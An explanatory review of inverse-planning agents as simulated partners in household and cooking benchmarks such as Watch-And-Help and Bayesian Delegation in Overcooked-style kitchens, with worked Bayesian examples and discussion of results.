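# Inverse-planning agents as simulated partners in household and cooking tasks

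## Inferring a goal from actions, and which agent does it

Inverse planning is a way to infer an agent's goal from its actions. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) introduces its household robot helper with an example. A person in a kitchen walks to a cabinet and takes out two forks. The robot doesn't know the person's goal, but the forks suggest two place settings, so the person will probably need two plates next. The settings could be for the dining table or the coffee table. The robot hands the person the two plates because it is fairly sure about the plates and has no good reason to pick either table.

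Researchers often train and test helpers of this kind with a program that simulates the human. *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021) uses such a program in a challenge built around household chores, and the 2023 work is its online successor. Related research uses cooking games modelled on the video game *Overcooked*, in which several players share a kitchen. The simulated human in *Watch-And-Help* plans towards a goal it already knows and does not infer its partner's goal, whereas every agent in the cooking work infers what the others are doing.

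### States, goals and plans

A state is a full description of the world at one moment, including where the plates are, which cupboards are open and where the person is. An action changes one state into another, usually at some cost, such as one time step. A goal is a state, or a set of states, that the agent acts to bring about. Watch-And-Help represents goals as lists of conditions with counts, such as two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table, where any two plates count. A plan is a course of action that leads from the current state to the goal, and an optimal plan does so at the lowest expected cost.

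The later work builds on the formulation in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009). Their experiments used simple mazes, but they also sketch how the terms would apply to a restaurant's head chef. The state would include the kitchen staff, ingredients, burners and counter space, and the chef's actions would include assigning jobs as well as cooking. If the chef sends a line cook for two raw eggs, the request fits a frittata and a soufflé equally well. An observer who has seen just that request can't tell which dish the chef is making, but can give each one a probability and revise it when the chef does something else.

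Partial observability means that an agent cannot see the whole state. The simulated human in Watch-And-Help sees only the objects in its own room that are not inside closed containers, so it keeps a belief about where everything else might be, and it has to search. This makes its actions harder to interpret. Someone who opens a cupboard and walks away empty-handed may have been looking for wine glasses that were elsewhere, but an observer who assumes that the person knew where the glasses were would count this as evidence against any goal involving wine glasses. Baker and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent in the maze sees everything. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption in a treasure-hunt game, where the model infers the other player's goal and beliefs together.

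An agent with bounded rationality makes sensible plans that fall short of the best possible, typically because planning takes time and computation. Programmers can model this by adding randomness to the agent's choices or by cutting its planning short, and the papers on household and cooking tasks use both methods.

### The formula

Planning runs from a goal to actions. An observer has the actions and wants the goal, so the observer takes a model of planning and runs it backwards. Baker and colleagues compare this to vision, which researchers often describe as graphics in reverse: the eye receives an image and the brain works back to the scene that produced it. Their model rests on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the principle of rationality, the expectation that agents will tend to pursue their desires efficiently, given what they believe. Bayes' rule does the reversing:

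P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(a₁ | s₁, goal) × P(a₂ | s₂, goal) × …

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of each goal after the observer has seen the actions. P(goal) is the prior, the probability of that goal before the observer has seen them. Each remaining factor is an action likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would take action a in state s. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every candidate goal, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.

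Common sense about what people do in kitchens belongs in the prior. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to a household helper and gives a low prior to goals such as putting food in the dishwasher or laying a table with wildly mismatched numbers of plates and cutlery.

The likelihoods need a planner. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, write the likelihood as a soft-max, a function that turns values into probabilities:

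P(a | s, goal) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s under the goal in question. In these tasks value is negative cost, where the cost is that of the action itself plus the expected cost of everything still to do afterwards. The denominator sums over every action a′ available to the agent in that state. The best action is the most probable, and every available action has a probability above zero. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the observer assumes the agent chooses its best action. Ying and colleagues write the same function in terms of costs, so their version has a minus sign in front of β.

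Other approaches use a large record of past behaviour to estimate how often people with a given goal take a given action. A planner needs no such record, so it can work out which actions would be sensible in a kitchen that nobody has used before. But the observer has to plan for every candidate goal, and a home has a great many. Zhang and colleagues describe methods of this type as accurate but slow and computationally demanding, and they train a language model to produce the probabilities directly.

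### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A person holding a plate stands between a dinner table and a dishwasher, five steps from each. Goal A is to put the plate on the table, and goal B is to put it in the dishwasher. The observer initially considers both goals equally likely. The person can step towards the table or the dishwasher, and steps towards the table.

Under goal A, that move is worth −5 because the whole trip takes five steps. The other move is worth −7 because going the wrong way adds one step out and one step back. Under goal B, the first move is worth −7 and the other is worth −5.

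With β = 1, the likelihood of the observed step is exp(−5) / (exp(−5) + exp(−7)) = 0.88 under goal A and 0.12 under goal B. The priors are equal, so the posterior for the table is also 0.88. If the person takes a second step the same way, the table is four steps off and the dishwasher six. Under either goal, the better move is still better by two steps, and the soft-max depends only on differences, so the likelihoods are again 0.88 and 0.12. The posterior for the table rises to 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²) = 0.98.

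| β assumed by the observer | Posterior for the table after one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |

The prior can favor a different goal from the one the actions suggest. If this household nearly always clears up at this hour, and the observer starts with a probability of only 0.2 for the table goal, then with β = 1 the posterior for that goal is 0.65 after one step and 0.93 after two.

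A helper usually cares as much about what the person will do next as about the goal. Baker and colleagues predict the next action by weighting what each goal would lead the agent to do by that goal's posterior probability. In the example with equal priors and β = 1, the chance after the first step that the next step also goes towards the table is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 0.79. This is lower than the 0.88 probability that the table is the goal, because even a person heading for the table sometimes takes a wrong step.

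### What β does

At β = 0, the observer assumes the agent acts at random, so every action is equally likely under every goal and the actions give no information about the agent's goal. As β grows, the observer assumes the agent is closer to perfect, until a single departure from the best route to a goal nearly rules that goal out.

In the formula, β is the observer's assumption about the person. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which uses the same soft-max for cooking tasks, defines it as the degree to which an agent believes that others are acting optimally. This assumption can be too high or too low. Suppose the person with the plate is heading for the dishwasher but wanders as much as β = 0.25 implies. Their first step will go towards the table 38 per cent of the time, and when it does, a helper that assumes β = 1 will give the wrong goal a probability of 0.88. If the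 person instead walks straight to the table while the helper assumes β = 0.25, the posterior reaches only 0.92 after all five steps, by which time the person has arrived and no longer needs help.

Baker and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in fitting their models. A high β fits the shortest path very well but a noisy path very badly, while a low β fits most paths moderately but none closely. Their best-fitting value was 2 in one maze experiment and 5 in another, where the paths were less noisy. These values do not carry over directly to other settings, because β multiplies a cost and so depends on the unit of cost. If every step cost ten points instead of one, β would have to be ten times smaller to describe the same behaviour.

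A low β is only one possible explanation for odd behaviour. Baker and colleagues begin with the example of a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs back the other way. She may be erratic, which a low β would capture, but she may also have changed her mind about where she was going or finished an errand on the way to somewhere else. A model with a single fixed goal can account for a detour only as noise, so the researchers also built versions in which goals can change and versions with subgoals. Similarly, in a kitchen, a person who sets out to lay the table and goes by way of the dishwasher may just be dropping off a dirty cup.

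Human observers also seem to allow for some mistakes. In Ying and colleagues' treasure-hunt game, players watched the other agent slightly longer than the model did. The researchers suggest that players may have been considering that its last move could be an error.

The simulated human in Watch-And-Help has no β. Its bounded rationality comes from its search, which simulates possible futures before choosing a plan. *Watch-And-Help* (2020), a preprint, lists the settings that affect the plan's quality, including how many futures the planner simulates and how far ahead each one runs. The helper in the online version uses such a planner to infer the person's goal. For each goal it guesses, it predicts what the person will do over the next stretch of time, and it drops the guess if the person does something outside the prediction. The soft-max would lower a goal's probability gradually, but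 this test either keeps a guess or drops it, so one stray step can remove a correct guess until the helper draws new ones. Holding several guesses with the same goal but different predicted plans gives some protection, since a step that contradicts one plan may fit another.

### Which agent infers

The work on simulated partners divides the planning and the inferring in three ways.

**In Watch-And-Help, the simulated human only plans, and the helper infers her goal.** The simulated human, Alice, knows her goal and plans from it and from what she can see. The helper, Bob, watches one demonstration of Alice doing the task, works out her goal and then joins her in a different apartment. Alice makes a new plan at every step, so she responds to Bob only through the changes he makes to the world, without inferring what he is trying to do.

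The baseline Bob in the original challenge does not use inverse planning either. Puig and colleagues trained a neural network classifier to predict, from the demonstration, how many times each of 30 possible conditions appears in the goal. They introduced inverse planning in the online version, which has no demonstration, so the helper has to infer the goal while the task is under way. The simulated human uses the same planner in both versions and does not infer the helper's goal in either.

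A good score with Alice therefore shows only that a helper can cope with a partner that reacts to moved objects, not with one that tries to understand the helper. In the preprint's example, Bob wrongly infers that a wine glass belongs in the dishwasher, while Alice's goal is to put it on the dinner table. They keep moving the glass back and forth. A real person in Alice's place avoided the conflict by dealing with other objects first.

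**Every agent infers and plans.** Wang and colleagues use this arrangement in their cooking games, with an algorithm called Bayesian Delegation. All the agents know the recipe and share the reward for completing it, so they only have to infer who is doing which part of the work. In making a salad, one cook might chop the tomato while the other chops the lettuce. If only one of them can reach the knife and only the other can reach the tomato, they have to chop it together. Each agent applies the formula to allocations, which assign every agent, itself included, to a sub-task such as chopping the tomato. Two agents and two sub-tasks give four possible allocations. The likelihood of an allocation is the product of one soft-max term for each agent.

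In these kitchens, no agent is singled out as the one the others help. Each agent adjusts to partners that are also adjusting to it, which Alice and Bob never do, so a result from one setting is weak evidence about the other.

**The helper models a person who in turn expects to be understood.** Someone carrying two plates to the table might say, "Could you get the forks?" without saying how many or where to put them, because the helper can see the plates and can be trusted to work out the rest. In the formula, this changes Q, the value of an action or remark, which now depends on what the helper will do in response. The helper's model of the person therefore has to include the person's model of the helper. In Bayesian Delegation, by contrast, agents draw their inferences from what any outside observer could see, and they choose actions to get the cooking done, without trying to make those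 actions easier for a partner to interpret.

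## The planning agent that plays the human in Watch-And-Help

Researchers who want to train a helper need someone for it to help over thousands of trials. In Watch-And-Help, a planning agent called Alice plays this role.

### The task and its scoring

Bob watches a recording of Alice, then helps her in an apartment where the objects are in different places. He can't repeat her movements, so he has to work toward the same goal. During training, Bob receives Alice's true goal as the correct answer, but during testing he has only the recording.

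Alice's planner also produced the recordings. According to the instructions for the *Watch-And-Help* code, users can make new ones by running Alice alone. The researchers used 1,011 tasks for training, plus 5,303 extra demonstrations only to train goal inference. Bob therefore learns to recognise goals from the behaviour of the same planner he will later work with, without seeing any examples of real people doing the tasks.

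The goals come from five activities. Each activity has its own set of goal predicates, and there are 30 types in all.

| Activity | Types | Goal predicates |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a dinner table | 4 | Plate, fork, water glass, wine glass on the dinner table |
| Put groceries away | 7 | Cupcake, pancake, pound cake, pudding, apple, juice, wine in the fridge |
| Prepare a meal | 8 | The same seven items, or a coffee pot, on the dinner table |
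| Wash dishes | 4 | Plate, fork, water glass, wine glass in the dishwasher |
| Read a book | 7 | Alice holding a book; Alice sitting on the sofa; cupcake, pudding, apple, juice, wine on the coffee table |

A goal has between two and eight predicates, each with a count. Many objects appear in more than one activity. A cupcake can end up in the fridge, on the dinner table or on the coffee table, so an observer who sees Alice pick one up can't tell from that alone which of three activities she is doing.

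The two test sets contain 100 tasks each. Every goal in the first set is a new combination of predicates from a single activity. Goals in the second set mix two activities, such as putting groceries away and washing dishes.

An episode ends in success when every predicate in Alice's goal is true, and in failure if that hasn't happened after 250 steps. The success rate is the share of episodes that end in success. Speedup compares the same task with and without Bob:

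speedup = (steps Alice needs alone) / (steps Alice and Bob need together) − 1

The cumulative reward combines success and speed. Reaching the goal adds 1 and each step subtracts 0.004, so success at step T gives a reward of 1 − 0.004 × T. A failed episode gives −1.

Suppose Alice needs 120 steps alone. If Bob's help reduces this to 80, the speedup is 0.5 and the reward rises from 0.52 to 0.68. If he gets in the way and they need 160, the speedup is −0.25 and the reward drops to 0.36. Finishing on the last step scores 0 and failing to finish scores −1, so a helper who delays Alice past the limit by a single step can lower the reward by a full point.

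Alice sometimes fails to finish within the limit when she works alone. In the two-activity tasks she succeeded 95.4 per cent of the time, and a helper's success rate there means little unless compared with that figure. Her choices also involve chance, so Watch-And-Help ran each test task five times with different random seeds.

### The apartments

The benchmark runs in VirtualHome-Social, which the researchers built by extending an earlier simulator, VirtualHome, so that several agents could act at the same time and see each other's actions. Bob trains in five of the simulator's seven apartments, and the Help stage of the test takes place in the other two.

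Agents can walk towards something, open it, grab it or put it somewhere. Each walking step covers at most a metre, so walking takes up much of the 250-step limit. Alice works from a scene graph rather than the camera images the simulator can supply. In this symbolic description, each node is an object and each edge is a spatial relation between two objects, such as a plate being on a table. A person can also take over Alice's body through an interface that lists the visible objects and the actions available for each.

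On average, an agent has 167 actions to choose from at each step, so a plan of ten actions has roughly 10²² possible versions, too many to search one by one. Alice therefore uses a hierarchical planner, which first puts her sub-goals in order and then finds the actions for each.

### Looking for a wine glass

The conference slides for *Watch-And-Help* illustrate Alice's planning with a wine glass that she has to put in the dishwasher. The glass might be in a drawer, in the fridge, in a cabinet or on the counter. The events below are invented to fit that example.

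Alice is standing in the kitchen. She receives the part of the scene graph that covers the room she is in, except for anything inside closed containers. The counter is bare, and the drawer, fridge and cabinet are shut.

Alice knows which objects are in the apartment but not where they are, so she keeps a probability distribution over each object's possible locations. The distribution starts out uniform, at 0.25 for each of the four places. After she sees that the counter is bare, she updates its probability to zero, and the other three rise to one third each. The uniform start leaves out what people know about where things belong in a kitchen, so Alice treats the wine glass as equally likely to be in the fridge or the cabinet.

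Next she draws one possible world from this belief, in which every unseen object has a definite location, such as the glass in the cabinet. She keeps this guess until she sees something that contradicts it, and then redraws only the locations of the affected objects. If she redrew every location at every step, she might set off for the cabinet, turn towards the fridge a moment later and then turn back.

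The upper level of the planner now lists the available sub-goals, which are the unmet predicates that she could achieve in the sampled world. Her goal specifies only kinds of object, but a sub-goal has to identify particular ones, because the lower level plans how to fetch a specific glass. If the goal calls for two plates on the table and the sampled world contains plates number 12 and 52, she has two sub-goals, one for each plate.

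Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) chooses the order of the sub-goals, because a bad order sends Alice back and forth across the apartment. Each branch of the search tree is a choice of which sub-goal to pursue next. Each simulation follows the tree partway down, plays out an imagined continuation and records how well it went for every choice along the way. Later simulations mostly follow the choices that have done well so far, but some follow choices that the search has hardly tried. Even eight sub-goals have 40,320 possible orders, and the search samples only some of them.

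Suppose the wine glass comes first. The lower level, a regression planner, works backwards from the finished sub-goal. To put the glass in the dishwasher, Alice has to be holding it. To hold it, she has to grab it, which requires an open cabinet within reach, and for that she has to walk to the cabinet. She can walk right now, so the search stops there.

Alice takes the first action of this plan, one step towards the cabinet, while Bob takes an action of his own. She then discards the plan and makes a new one from a new observation. Replanning takes about 0.05 seconds on average, fast enough for a person to play alongside her.

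A few steps later she reaches the cabinet, opens it and finds an apple but no glass. The cabinet's probability falls to zero, and the drawer and the fridge rise to one half each. Her sampled world is now wrong about the glass, so she samples again, and the new sample places the glass in the fridge. She closes the cabinet and sets off for the fridge.

Bob can shorten Alice's search by opening the fridge while she is in the room, because she then sees the glass and walks straight to it. The slides show the same thing happening with a bottle of wine. Bob can also mislead her by moving something she has already seen. In another example from the slides, he takes an apple that Alice saw in a cabinet, and she goes back to the cabinet to fetch it. Her belief changes only when she sees something new, and she doesn't account for what Bob may have done in the meantime.

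### Where her bounded rationality comes from

Alice's plans are not optimal, partly because she draws one possible arrangement of the objects and plans as though it were certain. Suppose the glass is equally likely to be in a drawer right beside her or in a fridge six steps away. Looking in the drawer first would take almost no time, but about half the time she will draw a world with the glass in the fridge and go there first. People who watched recordings of her noticed that she sometimes searched rooms in an odd order.

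The other cause is the limited search, which a programmer can also tune through a coefficient that controls how often the search tries neglected options. The division into two levels can also lead two agents to block each other's way, because the agent chooses sub-goals without planning the exact route.

Alice's mistakes come in runs, because a wrong guess about the glass lasts until she opens the fridge, whereas the soft-max formula gives every step its own separate chance of a mistake. An observer who assumed that she knew where everything was would multiply together the likelihoods of her six steps and could become very confident that her goal involved food, even though all six steps came from the same wrong guess.

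Alice closes containers because of a rule the researchers added, separate from her planning. None of the 30 predicate types requires a closed door, and closing one uses a step, so a planner that counted only steps would leave every cupboard open. Under the rule, Alice closes a container when she finds nothing in it that her goal requires, or when she has finished taking things out or putting things in. The researchers found that this made her behave more like a person at home. The rule also affects Bob, since anyone in the room can see a cupboard's contents only while it is open.

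### Why a planner

*Watch-And-Help* uses a planning agent to play the human, rather than training a policy (a learned rule for choosing actions) to copy recordings of people doing chores. Carroll and colleagues had already trained policies on human demonstrations in 2019, for an *Overcooked* environment. *Watch-And-Help* rejects this approach on the grounds that such policies would not reliably complete complex tasks when the agent sees only part of its surroundings. This is a judgement, as the researchers did not train such a policy to check.

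I think it is a reasonable one for this benchmark.

A copied policy depends on recordings of similar situations, while the planner needs only a goal and a scene graph and can produce thousands of demonstrations without human volunteers. But Alice shows human habits only if a programmer writes them in, as happened with the cupboard doors.

### What Alice leaves out

Alice never changes her goal. A person who can't find the wine glasses may settle for water glasses, but Alice keeps looking for wine glasses until the episode ends.

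Alice also has no model of what Bob wants. One version of Bob runs the same planner as Alice, except that when he knows her true goal, he removes from his own list whichever sub-goal she is about to pursue. Alice's planner has no such step, so if both of them are heading for the same fork, only Bob can avoid the clash. She can't decide to leave the forks to him and fetch the plates instead.

This explains how she gets stuck in the tug-of-war over the wine glass. Each time Bob moves it, a predicate that was true becomes false and returns to her list of sub-goals. Her planner then finds a way to put the glass back, and it keeps no record that this has happened several times.

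VirtualHome-Social can pass messages between agents, but Alice doesn't use them, so she can't tell Bob that he has the wrong glass or ask him where the forks are.

### What a partner like this can test

Alice is well suited to testing whether a helper can infer a goal from a competent demonstration and pursue it in an unfamiliar apartment. She is also a fair test of whether the helper can stay out of the way of someone doing the same task. She responds to changes in the world, so a helper can't rely on a fixed script. She doesn't model Bob, the helper, so researchers can swap one helper for another and attribute any difference in results beyond chance to the helper.

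Tests with Alice can't show whether a helper's actions make sense to the person receiving the help. A Bob who wanders about for no visible reason and then delivers the right plate gets the same score as one whose intentions are obvious throughout, provided that they take the same number of steps and Alice sees the same things. The first Bob might well do worse with a real person, who could start checking his work or fetch the plate themselves. Tests with Alice also can't show how a helper copes with someone who changes their mind or deliberately leaves it part of the job.

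Helpers that use inverse planning face a further problem. In the online version of the benchmark, the helper predicts the simulated human's actions with the same planner that produces them, so its model of her is about as good as a model can be. Its model of a real person would never be that good. Puig and colleagues found no significant difference in their helper's performance when ten real people took over the role. That is encouraging, but a test with ten people could easily miss a moderate drop.

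### Which version later work uses

The name Watch-And-Help, and parts of Alice's planner, turn up in several later projects, with changes that affect what the results mean.

Online Watch-And-Help uses what Puig and colleagues describe as the same hierarchical planner, but in their formulation both agents can see the whole world state. The simulated human doesn't need to search, so her imperfections come only from the planner's limits. Full visibility also means that Bob can't help by opening a cupboard and revealing what is inside, as he can in the original. A speedup of 0.5 is therefore not equivalent across the two versions.

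Zhang and colleagues run the online task in version 2.2.4 of the VirtualHome simulator, whereas the original code requires 2.2.0. They describe the agents' planner only as MCTS conditioned on a goal. They are less clear about how much the agents can see. They list partial observability among the difficulties of the household task, but their sample prompt gives the helper the contents of the fridge, the microwave and the cabinets before the person has moved anything. They state that training and testing use different apartments, but their appendix lists apartment 3 under both.

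*GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024) keeps the MCTS planner for the simulated human and adds the ability to request help and answer questions. Both agents see only part of the apartment. *Smart Help* (2024) instead uses the planner for the helper, as a baseline. It keeps only the MCTS level because its environment doesn't require low-level planning.

Communicative Watch-And-Help differs most from the original. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) uses it for ten episodes in which the agents receive a common goal and can send each other messages of up to 500 characters per frame. The rule about closed containers still applies, so the agents have to search, but no agent has a hidden goal for another to infer.

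## Bayesian Delegation: dividing the work in a shared kitchen

Alice can't divide the work with Bob because she has no model of what he is doing. In the simulated kitchens of Wang and colleagues, the cooks divide the work at every step by using Bayesian Delegation to infer who is on which sub-task. They all know the recipe, so no cook has a hidden goal. They can see the whole kitchen, but they can't send messages or look at one another's plans.

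The work appeared at conferences in 2020 and as a journal article in 2021. The journal version reverses the order of the two lead authors, so some later papers cite it as Wu and colleagues.

### Three kitchens, three recipes

Each kitchen is a small grid with counters, food, plates, knife stations and a delivery square. At every time step, all the agents act at once, each moving one square or staying where it is. Two agents can't enter the same square or walk through each other, and if they try, they stay put. An agent picks up an object by walking into it, puts it down by walking into a counter, and chops food by carrying it to a knife. It can hold only one object and can't pass it directly to a partner, so it has to put the object on a counter for the partner to pick up.

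The kitchens differ only in where the counters stand. In Open-Divider, agents can walk freely between the two sides. In Partial-Divider, they must pass through a narrow gap, where they easily block each other. In Full-Divider, a counter confines each agent to its own half of the room, and neither can finish a recipe alone.

In the simplest recipe, Tomato, the agents chop a tomato, put it on a plate and deliver it. Tomato+Lettuce adds a second dish with chopped lettuce. In Salad, both vegetables go on one plate. Three recipes in three kitchens make nine tasks, and each attempt ends when the food reaches the delivery square or after 100 steps.

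Wang and colleagues write every sub-task as Merge(X, Y), which means bringing X and Y to the same place. Chopping a tomato is Merge(unchopped tomato, knife), and serving a salad is Merge(plate of salad, delivery square). Chopping has to happen at the knife station, which can't move, but a plate and a chopped tomato can be combined on any counter, so the cooks have to end up at the same one.

Each sub-task has preconditions. For example, the cooks must chop a tomato before they plate it. The order is otherwise open, which causes much of the difficulty in Salad. Once both vegetables are chopped, the cooks can combine them and then plate them, or plate either one first and add the other. Any of these orders works if both cooks follow it, but if one carries the plate to the lettuce while the other carries the lettuce to the tomato, they will get in each other's way.

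### Choosing an allocation

An agent first lists every possible allocation of agents to sub-tasks that are ready to start. Several agents can share a sub-task, so k available sub-tasks and n agents give kⁿ allocations, or 64 for four sub-tasks and three cooks.

The agent then gives each allocation a prior probability:

P(allocation) ∝ Σ 1 / V(sub-task)

The sum runs over the sub-tasks in the allocation, and V is the estimated cost of finishing each sub-task from the current state. Each time step costs 1 and moving costs an extra 0.1, so an agent with nothing useful to do is better off standing still. A sub-task with a cost of 5 adds 0.2 to the weight of its allocation, and one with a cost of 10 adds 0.1. The prior therefore favours allocations that the team can finish soon. An agent can calculate it without observing its partner.

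As the agents move, each one updates these probabilities by inverse planning, inferring allocations rather than goals from every agent's latest move. It then picks the most probable allocation and acts on it as though it were certain.

When someone finishes a sub-task or a new one becomes available, the agent starts again from a fresh prior. This stops old evidence about the tomato from affecting a decision about the plate, but the agent also never learns a partner's habits, such as always preferring to do the plating.

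In an example with invented numbers, agents i and j have a tomato and a lettuce to chop. The prior is 0.3 for each way of splitting the work, 0.2 for both agents on the tomato and 0.2 for both on the lettuce. After both agents move, agent i's move has a likelihood of 0.8 if it is working on the tomato and 0.2 if it is working on the lettuce. Agent j's move is less informative, with a likelihood of 0.4 for the tomato and 0.6 for the lettuce.

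| Allocation | Prior | i's move | j's move | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i tomato, j lettuce | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.144 | 0.56 |
| i lettuce, j tomato | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.024 | 0.09 |
| Both tomato | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.25 |
| Both lettuce | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.024 | 0.09 |

The two ways of splitting the work were equally probable before anyone moved, and one move by each agent separated them. Agent i now goes for the tomato and agent j for the lettuce. The second most probable allocation has both agents on the tomato, because agent j's move fitted the lettuce only slightly better than the tomato. If the next pair of moves has the same likelihoods, the probability of the leading allocation rises to 0.73.

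For simplicity, the example gives a move the same likelihood whether the agent is chopping the tomato alone or with help, although a joint plan can call for different moves from a solo one.

### Why an agent infers its own role

Agent j's calculation includes a probability for what j itself is doing, even though j could remember which sub-task it had chosen. Wang and colleagues have each agent ignore that private knowledge and reason only from the history that everyone can see.

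Suppose j was heading for the tomato when it made its move in the example. If j relied on its memory, it would be certain that it was working on the tomato. Agent i, which has seen only the moves, would infer that j was probably working on the lettuce and would keep heading for the tomato. Both would then go for the same tomato, each with a different idea of the team's plan. By reasoning from the public history instead, j reaches the same 0.56 probability as i and turns to the lettuce.

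The two agents' probabilities don't match exactly because each agent estimates its own costs with a partly random search. Two agents with the same history can therefore disagree when allocations are nearly tied, but their next moves give both more evidence. In one run of Salad in Partial-Divider, both agents were at first unsure which of them should chop the lettuce, and their beliefs converged as they moved. They later converged on the order of assembly too, dropping the option of plating the lettuce first in favour of starting with the tomato.

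### From a sub-task to a move

Once the sub-tasks are allocated, the agents plan their movements using bounded real-time dynamic programming. The planner keeps a low and a high estimate of how much effort it would take to finish a sub-task from each state. The low estimate starts as the distance on the grid ignoring the counters, and the high estimate starts as the length of the shortest paths if nobody passes anything across the counters. Simulated runs through the kitchen bring the two estimates closer together. The planner stops when they are close enough, or after 100 runs of up to 75 steps each.

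If the partner is on a different sub-task, the agent plans a best response. It predicts what the partner would do if everyone else stood still, then treats those moves as part of how the kitchen behaves, like a moving obstacle, and finds its own best route around them. In Partial-Divider, an agent that expects its partner to come through the gap with a plate can wait for it to pass. The prediction is fairly shallow because the imagined partner ignores the agent, while the real one is planning around the agent in the same way.

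If both agents are on the same sub-task, each imagines a central planner that controls them both. With five options for each agent, this planner chooses from 25 pairs of moves at every step. Each agent finds a good joint plan and carries out its own half. Because the agents plan separately, the halves may not fit together, for instance if one agent's plan uses a different stretch of counter from the other's.

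Agents in Full-Divider depend on these joint plans. When the tomato and the knife are on opposite sides, one agent puts the tomato on the dividing counter, and the other picks it up and takes it to the knife. This handover comes out of the planning, without Wang and colleagues having programmed it, because it is the most efficient way for the two agents to get the tomato to the knife.

Joint planning also has a weakness, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent can't tell when its part of a shared sub-task is over. For example, one agent may have to pass both the lettuce and the tomato across the counter for the other to chop. Once it has put down the lettuce, the rest of that sub-task is up to its partner, and it should get the tomato. But the sub-task doesn't end until the lettuce is chopped, so the agent may still count itself as busy with it. The agent also can't prepare for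 later work such as plating, because the algorithm only considers sub-tasks whose preconditions are already met.

### What each part contributes

Wang and colleagues compared Bayesian Delegation with four simpler agents. Most of these leave out one part of the algorithm, so the comparison also shows how much that part contributes. The invented example illustrates how the agents differ.

- **Uniform priors** gives every allocation the same starting probability and then updates as usual. It would begin at 0.25 for each of the four allocations, and the posterior for "i tomato, j lettuce" would be 0.48.
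- **Fixed beliefs** starts from the same prior as Bayesian Delegation but never updates it. The two ways of splitting the work would stay level at 0.3, however the agents moved.
- **Divide and conquer** rules out shared sub-tasks. Only the two splits would be left, and the posterior would be 0.86.
- **Greedy** picks whichever sub-task it can finish soonest and doesn't consider its partner.

The simpler agents all received the list of sub-tasks, and any agent without a valid sub-task moved at random, which often freed it when it was stuck. Bayesian Delegation didn't need these random moves. Wang and colleagues also tried two standard learning methods, deep Q-networks and Q-learning, on whole recipes without sub-tasks, but neither ever succeeded within the computing budget.

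In self-play, every cook runs the same algorithm. The figures below are averages over the nine tasks, with 20 random seeds. Completion is the share of sub-tasks the team finished. A shuffle is an action that undoes the one before it, such as stepping left and then right, or picking up a plate and putting it back.

| Agent | Steps, two cooks | Completion | Shuffles | Steps, three cooks | Completion | Shuffles |
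|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 34.5 | 0.96 | 1.6 |
| Fixed beliefs | 37.6 | 0.95 | 2.6 | 41.3 | 0.92 | 1.6 |
| Uniform priors | 50.4 | 0.94 | 5.3 | 56.8 | 0.91 | 5.0 |
| Divide and conquer | 71.6 | 0.61 | 13.1 | 67.2 | 0.67 | 4.9 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 0.57 | 17.2 | 75.9 | 0.62 | 12.0 |

With two cooks, the prior matters far more than the updating. Replacing the prior with uniform probabilities adds 15 steps, while switching off the updates adds just over two. The standard errors for Bayesian Delegation and fixed beliefs are 1.4 and 1.6 steps, so the smaller difference could easily be due to chance. Inference is the algorithm's main selling point, but in most of these small kitchens, two cooks who both start with a sensible guess about the next job seem to do nearly as well without watching each other.

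Updating becomes more valuable with three cooks, where the gap grows to almost seven steps and is harder to attribute to chance. It also matters for Salad in Full-Divider, where the cooks depend on each other and have to agree on one of three orders of assembly. Agents with fixed beliefs and Greedy agents both struggle with this task because, unless they happen to start with the same order, they have no way to agree on one later.

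The same two agents also get into deadlocks. Suppose one cook is holding a plate and the other is holding lettuce, and the two must be combined. One cook has to put its object down so that the other can pick it up, but neither adapts to its partner, so they can keep moving without making progress. An agent with Bayesian Delegation can yield to its partner as long as the team makes progress on one of the sub-tasks.

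Divide and Conquer does no better than Greedy with two cooks, even though it infers what its partner is doing. This is partly because both agents fail in the Full-Divider kitchen, since neither can represent two cooks working on the same sub-task. If all their runs in that kitchen counted as 100 steps, each would average about 57 steps in the other two kitchens, still far more than Bayesian Delegation's average over all three.

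The easiest task shows hardly any difference. When the recipe is Tomato and the kitchen is Open-Divider, all five agents perform about equally well.

Wang and colleagues emphasise that Bayesian Delegation is the only agent to do as well with three cooks as with two. However, divide and conquer also improved with a third cook, from 71.6 steps to 67.2, though it remained very slow. The third cook saved Bayesian Delegation less than one step, which is within the margin of error. An extra cook has little to add in a kitchen this small, and the algorithm succeeds by keeping them from getting in the way. Wang and colleagues don't expect this to hold as teams keep growing, and suggest that larger teams will need norms or a hierarchy.

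The rationality parameter β was 1.3 throughout. Wang and colleagues chose this value to match the judgements of 45 people who watched scenes from the kitchens, not to make the agents cook faster. The agents always take the move they rate highest, which would justify a higher value. With β at 1.3, each agent allows for more mistakes than its partner is likely to make.

### Cooking with a different kind of partner

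Self-play is an easy test because each agent's model of its partner is nearly correct. In the ad hoc tests, Wang and colleagues paired agents of different types that had never worked together. The table gives the average number of steps for each pairing. For two agents with uniform priors, the paper reports a slightly different average here than the 50.4 in its self-play results.

| Partner | With its own type | With Bayesian Delegation | With uniform priors | With fixed beliefs |
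|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform priors | 49.8 | 36.6 | – | 38.0 |
| Fixed beliefs | 37.6 | 38.3 | 38.0 | – |
| Divide and conquer | 71.6 | 59.1 | 59.9 | 60.4 |
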